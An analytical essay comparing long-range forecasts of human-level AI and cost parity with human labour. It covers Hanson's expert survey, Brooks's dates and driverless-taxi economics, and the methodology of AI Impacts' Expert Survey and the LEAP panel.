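Most forecasts of cheap humanoid robots are for the 2030s. Robin Hanson and Rodney Brooks, who have both worked as AI researchers, give dates one to three centuries later. Hanson extrapolated from experts' estimates of how far their fields had come. Brooks reasoned from the slow progress of self-driving cars and from his decades of building robots. Both forecast when machines will have human-level abilities, but neither said when those machines will cost less than people.

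### Hanson's survey

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson started from his own experience. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI. He guessed that in 20 years the areas he knew best had moved 5–10% of the way from their starting point to human-level abilities, without noticeably speeding up. A few others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

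Over the next five years, Hanson put the same question to experts he met at talks and workshops. The table combines his post with AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a summary by a research group that studies AI forecasts.

| Year | Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and colleagues | Probability | 5–10% | Steady |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady |
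| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Speeding up |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision processing | 5% | Slowing down |
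| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing down |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Speeding up |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Speeding up |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Speeding up |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had understood it 20 years earlier. Otherwise, they could look back and pick out areas that happened to have made great progress.

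The sample is small and consists of people Hanson happened to meet. Before 2014, nobody reported that progress was accelerating, but from then on, four of the six people who commented on pace did. Three of those four said the acceleration had begun within the previous two to five years, about when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, began to beat older methods.

### From percentages to dates

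If progress continues at the same pace, the time left is:

> years left = 20 ÷ fraction covered − 20

A field that covered 5% of the distance to human level in 20 years would need another 380 years at the same pace, and one that covered 10% would need another 180. Counting from 2012, they would reach human level in 2392 and 2192. The midpoint of those dates is 2292, but Hanson did not forecast human-level AI for 2300. He concluded in his post that it was probably at least a century away, and perhaps a great many centuries. In his book *The Age of Em*, he wrote that half of the subfields would take about two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable AI would probably take longer because it needs most of them.

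The result depends heavily on whose answer you use. Cardie's 20% for language implies another 80 years, and Hall's answer for computer-assisted training implies more than 1,980. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* uses the median answer and applies the same method to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers.

| Respondents | Number | Median date for human level in their subfield |
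|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 2044 |

Answers from researchers with less experience implied much earlier dates. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, so veterans were averaging it with slower decades. Alternatively, it suggests, newcomers may have overestimated the progress they had seen. If the faster pace was going to last, the newcomers' answers were the better guide. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating, whereas a straight-line extrapolation assumes a constant pace.

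People also give much earlier dates when asked directly. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that researchers expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years, even though most subfields seemed to have covered only 5–10% of the distance to it in the previous 20 years.

### Small steps and a shrinking population

Hanson defends a long timeline partly by arguing that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he notes that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. Similarly, the most-cited papers in every academic field receive only a small share of its citations. Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, was an unusually large step, but he thinks computing had seen comparable steps over the previous 70 years.

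He also thinks intelligence depends on many specialised tools rather than a few general ones. As evidence, he points out that researchers still could not reproduce the many small, messy things insects do, even with enough computing power to match an insect's brain.

Human-level AI is more likely to arrive much earlier than expected if progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. Suppose it is expected in 200 years. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year, or about 5% over the next decade. If it depends on thousands of small steps, it will take 200 years, give or take perhaps 10%, and has almost no chance of arriving in the next decade.

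But progress made in small steps can still be fast. The price of solar panels fell enormously, though no single year accounted for much of the change. Small steps can also come faster if more researchers, or AI systems, work on them. Hanson's forecast of centuries therefore also depends on the survey's estimate of how much is left to do.

More recently, Hanson has argued that falling birth rates will eventually shrink the world's population and economy, and that innovation will stall because there will be fewer inventors and fewer customers to pay for inventions. If AI research continued at its 2012 pace until 2070 and then declined by 2% a year, all the research after 2070 would add up to 50 years' worth at the 2012 pace, for a total of 108 years' worth since 2012. Even by the faster of Hanson's two estimates, human-level AI requires 180 years' worth, so it would never arrive unless the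 decline ended.

The population argument is therefore a reason to doubt the survey's dates as well as the more optimistic ones. But it assumes that people will keep doing the research. If AI systems can do enough of it, a smaller population need not slow progress. The number of human researchers could also grow for decades after the population peaks if a larger share of people worked in research.

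### How the survey's answers have held up

The forecasts for language turned out to be far too late. If progress continued at a constant pace, Cardie's answer would put human-level abilities in 2093 and Kautz's would put them in 2196. In 2014, Google's Peter Norvig told Hanson that translation and speech recognition had become usable but that answering harder questions still needed much improvement. Language models now answer difficult questions in most academic subjects and write fluently.

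The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges considered 26.7% of its sentences true, and 7.9% described an important event in the video. Hanson was right that the problem was hard, but today's leading models can usually describe a short video accurately.

AI systems also now prove long-standing mathematical conjectures and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though this does not mean that every subfield in the survey has reached human level. Dollar's answer of under 1% for robotic grasping still looks reasonable as a warning that physical skills would take longer, but the survey was less accurate about the timing of the faster fields.

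Hanson is cautious about impressive demonstrations because they once misled him. In 1983, reports of them convinced him that AI was getting close to human level, and he left graduate school to work on it. He wrote *When will computers be smarter than humans?* after GPT-3 came out. In it, he says that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. He gives a median date of 2150 for human-level AI and is "pretty sure" it won't arrive within 30 years.

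He bases this partly on shares of world income. Far more income goes to people than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI, whose share had long been tiny and was growing very slowly. Income share tracks useful work instead of demonstrations, but it can badly understate what machines do when their prices fall. For example, computers do vastly more arithmetic than people ever did by hand, yet far less income goes to computers than to people.

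Hanson is still sceptical in a recent essay, *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* He suspects that an AI that is brilliant at mathematics and coding will not easily learn other jobs, and that developers will have to put a lot of work into each one. He sees little progress in most other work, and AI may have improved so quickly at mathematics and code because they are unusually easy to check. He compares an AI with these skills to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics, which could not get rich by selling mathematical advice because the world needs so little of it.

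He also argues that AI companies' revenue has levelled off far below what would justify their spending, and that programmers' total pay has not noticeably risen, as he thinks it should if AI were making them much more productive. The argument about pay is weak because, if AI takes over programmers' work instead of helping them do more of it, their total pay could stay flat or fall while the amount of software grows. On revenue, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* points out that AI companies have grown faster than personal computer companies had at the same stage, although that doesn't rule out a plateau.

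*WorkBench Revisited* also reports rapid gains on office tasks, which makes it hard to argue that improvement is confined to mathematics and code. But Hanson's doubts are still reasonable for physical work and for jobs where results are hard to check.

### Brooks's 2200 and 2300

In 2018 the writer Martin Ford published interviews with AI experts, 18 of whom gave a date for AGI. The average date was 2099. Brooks was an outlier at 2200, while Ray Kurzweil said 2029. Without Brooks's answer, the average would still have been about 2093.

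The following year, Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, wrote that he wished he had said 2300, the date he was by then using in talks. He didn't calculate either date, but the post does include an argument for expecting AGI to take a long time:

1. A machine with human-level abilities across most tasks should be able to drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. AGI therefore cannot arrive before machines that can drive wherever people can.
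3. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, expected driverless cars to join the roads gradually over 30 to 50 years.
4. AGI should therefore arrive no earlier than 2049 to 2069.

Brooks considers driving "a very low bound" on AGI, so he expects AGI to take much longer. But he gives no reason in the post for the 231 to 251 years between that bound and 2300.

Brooks's use of Urmson's estimate is also questionable. In the comments, a reader quoted Urmson as expecting small-scale deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that Urmson was clearly talking about level 5 autonomy, the ability to drive on any road without human help. The reader's interpretation fits the quotation better, because "phase-in" refers to adoption. A machine that could drive anywhere would satisfy the second step of the argument long before most cars were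 driverless.

A lower bound of this kind is also only as reliable as the forecast behind it. If someone built AGI in 2040, it could drive, so the forecast for driverless cars would be wrong too. Brooks's argument shows that the two forecasts must be consistent, but not which one should change.

The argument applies only to definitions of AGI that include physical tasks. *My AI Opinions* instead defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50% chance of this by 2034 and 75% by 2045. An AI could meet that definition without being able to drive, and it could become cheaper than office workers before driverless cars could go everywhere.

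### Driverless taxis in 2026

In January 2018, Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) accepts that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this eight years earlier than he predicted. He doesn't count it as fully driverless because people still help the cars remotely.

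Waymo has kept growing. Its service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It provided about 357,000 rides a week in California that month, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Waymo grew faster than Brooks expected in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, where he thought it would go from five cities in 2025 to ten in 2026. He is probably still right that driverless taxis won't operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Even if Waymo nearly tripled its number of cities again, it would have only about 39.

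Brooks describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Customer service staff talk to passengers, remote workers give the cars instructions when they are stuck, and gig workers go out to do things like close a door a passenger left open. He says people believe the cars need remote instructions every few miles, but the companies don't publish a figure.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights and sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that replies were late and stationary cars blocked traffic. Waymo said it would update the cars to handle power cuts more decisively. Until the cars need less help, Waymo has to pay for enough staff to handle emergencies or accept that its service will fail in them, even if each worker can look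 after many cars on an ordinary day.

### The cost of a driverless mile

The most detailed recent cost estimates are for China. *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业”* (AutocarMax, 2026), a Chinese motoring column, reports the brokerage Shenwan Hongyuan's calculations for three generations of taxi at Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's driverless service.

| Vehicle | Price (yuan) | Labour per day | Total cost per day | Revenue per day | Profit per day |
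|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth generation | 480,000 | 230 | 575 | 240 | −335 |
| Sixth generation | 200,000 | 77 | 294 | 288 | −6 |
| Seventh generation | 180,000 | No figure | 254 | 320 | 66 |

Between the fifth and sixth generations, labour costs fell by 153 yuan a day, more than the 128-yuan fall in depreciation and maintenance. Labour now costs a third of what it did, which matches China's requirement of at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. Better software helped reduce the cost of a driverless ride only by letting each person supervise more cars.

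The profit on the seventh generation depends partly on Shenwan Hongyuan's assumption that fares will rise from 1.8 to 2 yuan a kilometre. At the old fare, the daily profit would be 34 yuan instead of 66.

AutocarMax also cites brokers' estimates that a taxi without a safety operator could cost 1.13 yuan a kilometre, compared with about 1.4 for an electric car with a driver. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is 26 cents a mile against 32. For a car that covers 100,000 kilometres a year, the saving is 27,000 yuan. The column's figure of 60,000 is too high for now, because it appears to be based on a possible future cost of 0.8 yuan a kilometre.

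These estimates suggest that driverless taxis cost about as much as taxis with human drivers in some Chinese cities. The saving should be larger in the United States, where drivers cost more, but the American figures are mostly fares rather than costs. In a survey that ended on 1 January 2026, Obi (2026), a company that compares ride prices, found that the median ride in San Francisco cost $17.25 with Waymo, $14.94 with Uber and $12.99 with Lyft. Tesla charged $7.39 but still had a safety driver in the car. Waymo can charge more because some passengers prefer its cars, and Tesla may be charging less than its costs to attract customers, so neither fare shows what a driverless ride costs to provide.

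Empty driving is another expense. Hubbard finds that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. If a car costs 50 cents a mile to run and half its miles are empty, each paid mile costs $1. Human drivers also travel empty between passengers, so a fair comparison has to count empty miles for both.

According to Tesla Mag's *Cybercab*, the investment firm ARK Invest expects driverless taxis operating on a large scale to charge 25 cents a mile, a tenth of its figure for a ride with a human driver. Tesla Mag points out that the forecast assumes a huge fleet, heavy use and settled regulations, and that ARK has a large investment in Tesla.

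Brooks's date for AGI could still be right even if driverless taxis become much cheaper than human drivers. Waymo's cars can be profitable in selected cities with remote help, while his argument is about machines that can drive anywhere without it. The rapid spread of Waymo's cars does make his lower bound of 2049 look too late, but it is little evidence for or against the two centuries he added to it.

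### Brooks's record and his four time scales

Brooks has reviewed his 2018 predictions every year and concludes that they have held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. The forecasts for self-driving cars that he collected from industry executives in 2017 did much worse. Eighteen of those 20 forecasts had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

However, Brooks mostly predicts that something will happen no earlier than a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it cannot show whether he is too pessimistic about events that have not happened yet. He also decides for himself whether an event has happened, and someone who cared only about getting a ride without a driver in the car would mark his 2032 prediction as wrong.

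Brooks's predictions about physical work have been the most accurate. By mid-2026, he had seen no robot that could find its way around a cluttered home with steps, and none that could reliably help an elderly person get out of bed or use the toilet. He had expected a laboratory robot to be able to carry a package from a van into a house no earlier than about 2025, and he has yet to see a plausible demonstration. Suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, but progress on hands with jointed fingers has been very slow.

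*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, which Brooks published in August 2026, explains why he expects change to be slow. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype about it can then spread within months. Widespread use typically takes another 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. Technologies that reshape the world economy, such as electricity in homes, need more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. In 1987, Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway, and 39 years later Waymo had a licence for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

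In sequence, these stages take at least 80 to 90 years, so an idea that researchers began exploring in 2026 might reshape the economy in the early 2100s. For this process to last until 2300, AI would need roughly 10 to 20 major research advances, each of which could begin only after the previous one was complete. Brooks doesn't make this calculation, but it shows that he would have to establish much more than the slow adoption of past technologies to support a date of 2300.

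When a reader suggested that AI might shorten these stages, Brooks replied that people make the mistake of believing "this time is different" about every technology. His examples are good evidence against expecting factories or homes to change within a year or two, but weaker evidence about software that runs on computers and phones people already own. According to *My AI Opinions*, personal computers were invaluable for most jobs about 20 years before they were used in most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. The essay gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

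### When AI does the research

Hanson's arithmetic assumes that progress continues at its average pace for 1992 to 2012. The next table shows how much the dates change if it doesn't. In the second row, the pace doubles every 20 years. In the third, it stays constant until the end of 2026 and then increases tenfold because AI systems do much of the research.

| Pace of progress | If the first 20 years covered 5% | If they covered 10% |
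|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2392 | 2192 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 2080 | 2061 |
| Ten times faster after 2026 | 2063 | 2043 |

Even a modest acceleration removes most of the delay. The third row's dates are probably still too late for language and mathematics, since they assume that research had covered only about 9–17% of the distance by 2026.

A constant pace was already doubtful in 2012, because AI researchers had achieved their past pace with rapidly growing computing power. If the price of computing fell tenfold every 7.7 years, it would fall by a factor of about 10^48 between 2020 and 2392. For the price of training GPT-3, a developer could then buy about 10^71 calculations, compared with Cotra's estimate of 10^41 for all the computation animal brains did during evolution. Since evolution produced human intelligence, it is very hard to believe that engineers would need 10^71 calculations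 to do the same.

Software rather than computing power may limit progress, as Hanson could reply, but he has also suggested that faster computers help researchers find better software. Physical limits would stop the price trend long before 2392, and progress might then slow. The extrapolated date could therefore be too early or too late, though the evidence since 2012 strongly suggests it is too late.

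Nobody knows how much faster AI systems will make AI research. *My AI Opinions* calls this one of the largest gaps in its author's forecast. Researchers have never had a huge supply of skilled labour but too few computers to test its ideas, and in that situation progress could speed up enormously or barely change. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Hanson lists other possible explanations for recent signs of faster progress, including a one-time jump, flawed benchmarks and a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

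80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) likewise concludes that the year's evidence has not settled the main disagreements, despite dramatic changes in programming. Some sceptics of fast change also treat AI research as the main exception. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a co-author of the essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the economy gradually, unless something like self-improving AI speeds this up. Even then, he says, no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, because employers would still have to adopt it.

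Faster AI research would help least where progress depends on physical experiments. An AI system can test a new training method on a computer, but someone still has to build a robot hand and run it for months to see whether its fingers wear out. The gap between the automation of office work and of physical work could therefore grow before it shrinks.

### What either forecast says about cost

Machines cannot match the cost of human labour on every task until they can do every task. If Hanson or Brooks is right about capability, 2192 or 2300 would therefore be the earliest possible date for cost parity across the whole economy. A forecast of the actual date would also require estimates of what the first human-level machines cost to run, how quickly that cost falls, how much supervision they need and what workers earn at the time.

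If costs halved every three years, a hundredfold cost gap would add about 20 years. That is little next to a forecast of two or three centuries, but it would matter a lot if human-level machines arrived in the 2030s. Hanson treats ability and price as separate conditions too. He expects the world economy to double every few months, instead of every 15 years, once human-level AI is "as cheap to rent as human workers", but he doesn't say when it will reach that price.

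Machines can become cheaper than biological labour at individual tasks before AGI arrives. Tractors became cheaper than horses, and calculators cheaper than clerks, without general intelligence. Driverless taxis may become cheaper than human drivers while robots still do household chores poorly.

Neither Hanson nor Brooks gives 2300 as the year when machines will become cheaper than people, and none of the main forecasts of machine costs gives that date either. RethinkX's predictions for robot labour end in 2045, and the later of Barnett's two dates for wages falling below subsistence is 2125.

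## Surveys that ask when machines will work better and more cheaply

Unlike Hanson's and Brooks's forecasts, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI covers cost. AI Impacts has run it four times since 2016, asking AI researchers when machines will be able to do all human work both better and more cheaply than people. The answers are therefore close to a forecast of cost parity across the whole economy, but they vary by decades with the wording of the question.

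### Four rounds of the survey

The first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Grace and colleagues adapted their definition from an earlier survey, which had asked about machines that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. Their definition was stricter, because machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

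AI Impacts words the question in two ways and assigns respondents to one or the other at random:

- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour (FAOL)** arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both versions tell respondents to ignore any advantage of being human, such as eligibility for jury service, and to judge whether machines could do the work rather than whether people would adopt them.

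| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI median | FAOL median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The medians for the first three rounds are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The last row is from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. In that round, 2,052 people replied, but AI Impacts excluded those it had invited by mistake.

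The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's launch. AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave similar answers to the others, so the wider sample doesn't explain the jump. The latest answers are two years old, and the same people would probably give earlier dates now.

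The medians also combine groups with very different forecasts. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Later rounds show the same pattern. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

In 2023 the FAOL date was 69 years later than the HLMI date, though the two questions should have almost the same answer. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every task in every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. The FAOL definition is also slightly easier to meet, because it requires only that people could build the machines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests several possible causes for the gap without settling on one.

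Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference could explain the whole gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts only if respondents thought a lasting disaster was quite likely. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds that the combined HLMI forecast reaches 80% in 2110. If disruption alone explained why the FAOL forecast reaches only 50% by about then, respondents would have to believe there is a 38% chance that some disruption stops progress for good.

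The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before they reach the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines will replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. So they have a hard case in mind when they answer, while people who get the HLMI question may never think of one.

Forecasts can be decades longer when they include the tasks that are hardest to automate. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be capable of automating various shares of the tasks people are paid to do. The median answers were 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. The question was about capability, so the answers are of little use for forecasting cost.

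Respondents may also think of a "task" as something short and well defined, and of an occupation as including more, such as dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes. If so, FAOL is the better guide to when machines could replace whole workers. But it is hard to believe that machines would be better and cheaper at every task for 50 years or more before they could do every job.

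### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts also varies how people give their answers. Half of the respondents give the number of years until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half give the probability that it happens within certain periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. If people's beliefs were consistent, their answers would imply the same dates either way, but the two groups answered very differently in the 2023 survey, according to Adamczewski's figures.

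| Question | Median time to a 50% chance | Median probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

AI Impacts combined each group's answers separately. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040) for respondents who gave years, and after 34 years (2057) for those who gave probabilities. Asking for probabilities has produced later dates in every round that the published papers cover.

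Nobody has shown why the two sets of answers differ. People may give a low probability when they are unsure, and most respondents had not thought much about the subject. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. AI Impacts combines the two sets, which is reasonable when neither is known to be better. But combining them doesn't help if both are wrong in the same direction.

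A third approach, like Hanson's survey, extrapolates from the progress respondents have seen in their own fields. In 2023 it gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. However, this estimate covers capability in separate fields and leaves out cost.

### How thousands of answers become one curve

AI Impacts turns the answers into a median date in three steps:

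1. Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.
2. A computer fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points. It chooses the curve with the smallest total squared difference between the fitted probabilities and the person's answers.
3. For every year, AI Impacts averages the probabilities on all the curves. The median forecast is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

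The second step introduces some errors because a gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it often cannot pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is small, although the odds rise from 9 to 1 to thousands to one. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

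The third step matters more. Suppose three people give probabilities of 2%, 10% and 90% for the same year. Their average is 34%, but their median is 10%. Optimists pull the average up in early years, and people who think the event may never happen pull it down in later years, so the median starts below the average and later overtakes it.

Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few very large answers distort the mean. The mean answer for a 90% chance of FAOL was about a million years, while the median was 100 years. Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very confident forecasts. That fails here because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result.

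Averaging forecasts can also give a probability that almost no respondent holds. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski finds one large group of respondents who think FAOL is nearly certain by then and another who think it has almost no chance. A combined probability near 50% reflects that split more than widespread uncertainty.

### One year or a range

Adamczewski argues that reports should give a range instead of a single year. He combines the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, uses the more flexible curves and takes the median. The table compares his result with that of the averaging method.

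| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His FAOL median is slightly earlier than the published 2116. He recommends summarising the results as a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range leaves out much of the disagreement among respondents, the middle half of whom gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

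He combines the two questions partly because people tend to quote only one of them. Of 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the two dates. One gave both, and six gave only the HLMI date, so their readers would not learn that a very similar question produced a date 69 years later.

A range is clearly better than a single year, but Adamczewski's is narrower than the evidence justifies. It spans 55 years, compared with 79 for HLMI alone and almost 800 for FAOL alone, because the median gives little weight to extreme answers. He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. His combined forecast also does not reach 20% until 2048, 17 years after the averaged HLMI forecast, a large difference for anyone planning for early automation. Separate ranges for HLMI and FAOL would show how much the question's wording affects the forecasts, though they would be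 less tidy.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AGI, in the eighth wave of the survey. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
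- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070.

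The date of 2050 assumes the event happens before 2100, so it is earlier than an ordinary median. Someone who held all of the experts' median views would give the event a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% around 2057.

AGI could also meet this definition while still costing more than human workers, because the limit is five times the cost of a worker, or about $234 an hour for an average American. If the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, that gap would close within a year. If the cost halves every three years, closing it would take about seven years. The limit covers only the cost of running the system, so employers would also have to pay for any checking.

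LEAP's median is later than the latest HLMI date of 2042, even though LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows a much higher cost. The two surveys asked different people, but the later date is another sign that respondents don't adjust their dates consistently when the target changes.

Dates can be much earlier when the question leaves out cost. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small online poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll asked only about capability, defining AGI as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. It found that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years.

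### Forecasting the opinions of a panel

LEAP's panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it first exists. This lets the institute settle the question without testing a system in every occupation. But panellists could take years to agree, particularly if a system does well on tests and businesses are slow to use it.

An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute about how to report such forecasts. In 2025 panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid) as the best match for AI progress by the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid one. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the results, presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

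In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Similarly, a panellist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that asking about the panel's later judgement made it possible to reward accurate answers. Murphy also defended presenting the results as probabilities, as long as the report made clear that they were about which of three scenarios would match best. In December 2025 the institute changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard was right that the wording mattered, because someone could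 expect 23% of the panel to choose a scenario while being certain that most would reject it.

The 2026 AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority of panellists will agree. The answers can therefore be read as probabilities, but only of that agreement.

### Two forecasts from November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

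Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Life after work*, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil also sees about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. The 2040 median is less than 14 years away, whereas Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes Erdil as having argued for timelines of several decades.

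Patel's date is for capability, and machines that match experts' work could be expensive at first. Progress in mathematics is also weaker evidence about fields where results are harder to check. Erdil's "full automation" sounds more like full automation of labour (FAOL), but its date is 58 years before the survey's latest FAOL median. Without an explicit cost condition, it can't be treated as a date for cost parity.

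The accuracy of recent forecasts does not show whose prediction for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is better. Epoch AI compared how well people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later had forecast AI progress in 2025. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who agree about AI's test scores next year can still disagree by decades about when it will automate most work.

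### What AI researchers know about cost and robots

The Expert Survey probably represents AI researchers' views fairly well. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group wrote to every author it could reach, paid respondents and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. According to Portfolio, researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less at the venues the survey covers.

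But researchers who build AI systems may not know much about wages, maintenance or supervision, and the cost condition seems to have had little effect on their answers. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) set out to update the earlier survey, whose definition had left out cost. Grace and colleagues report a median date of 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists. Their own respondents gave a similar date, 2057, although their survey also required machines to be cheaper than people.

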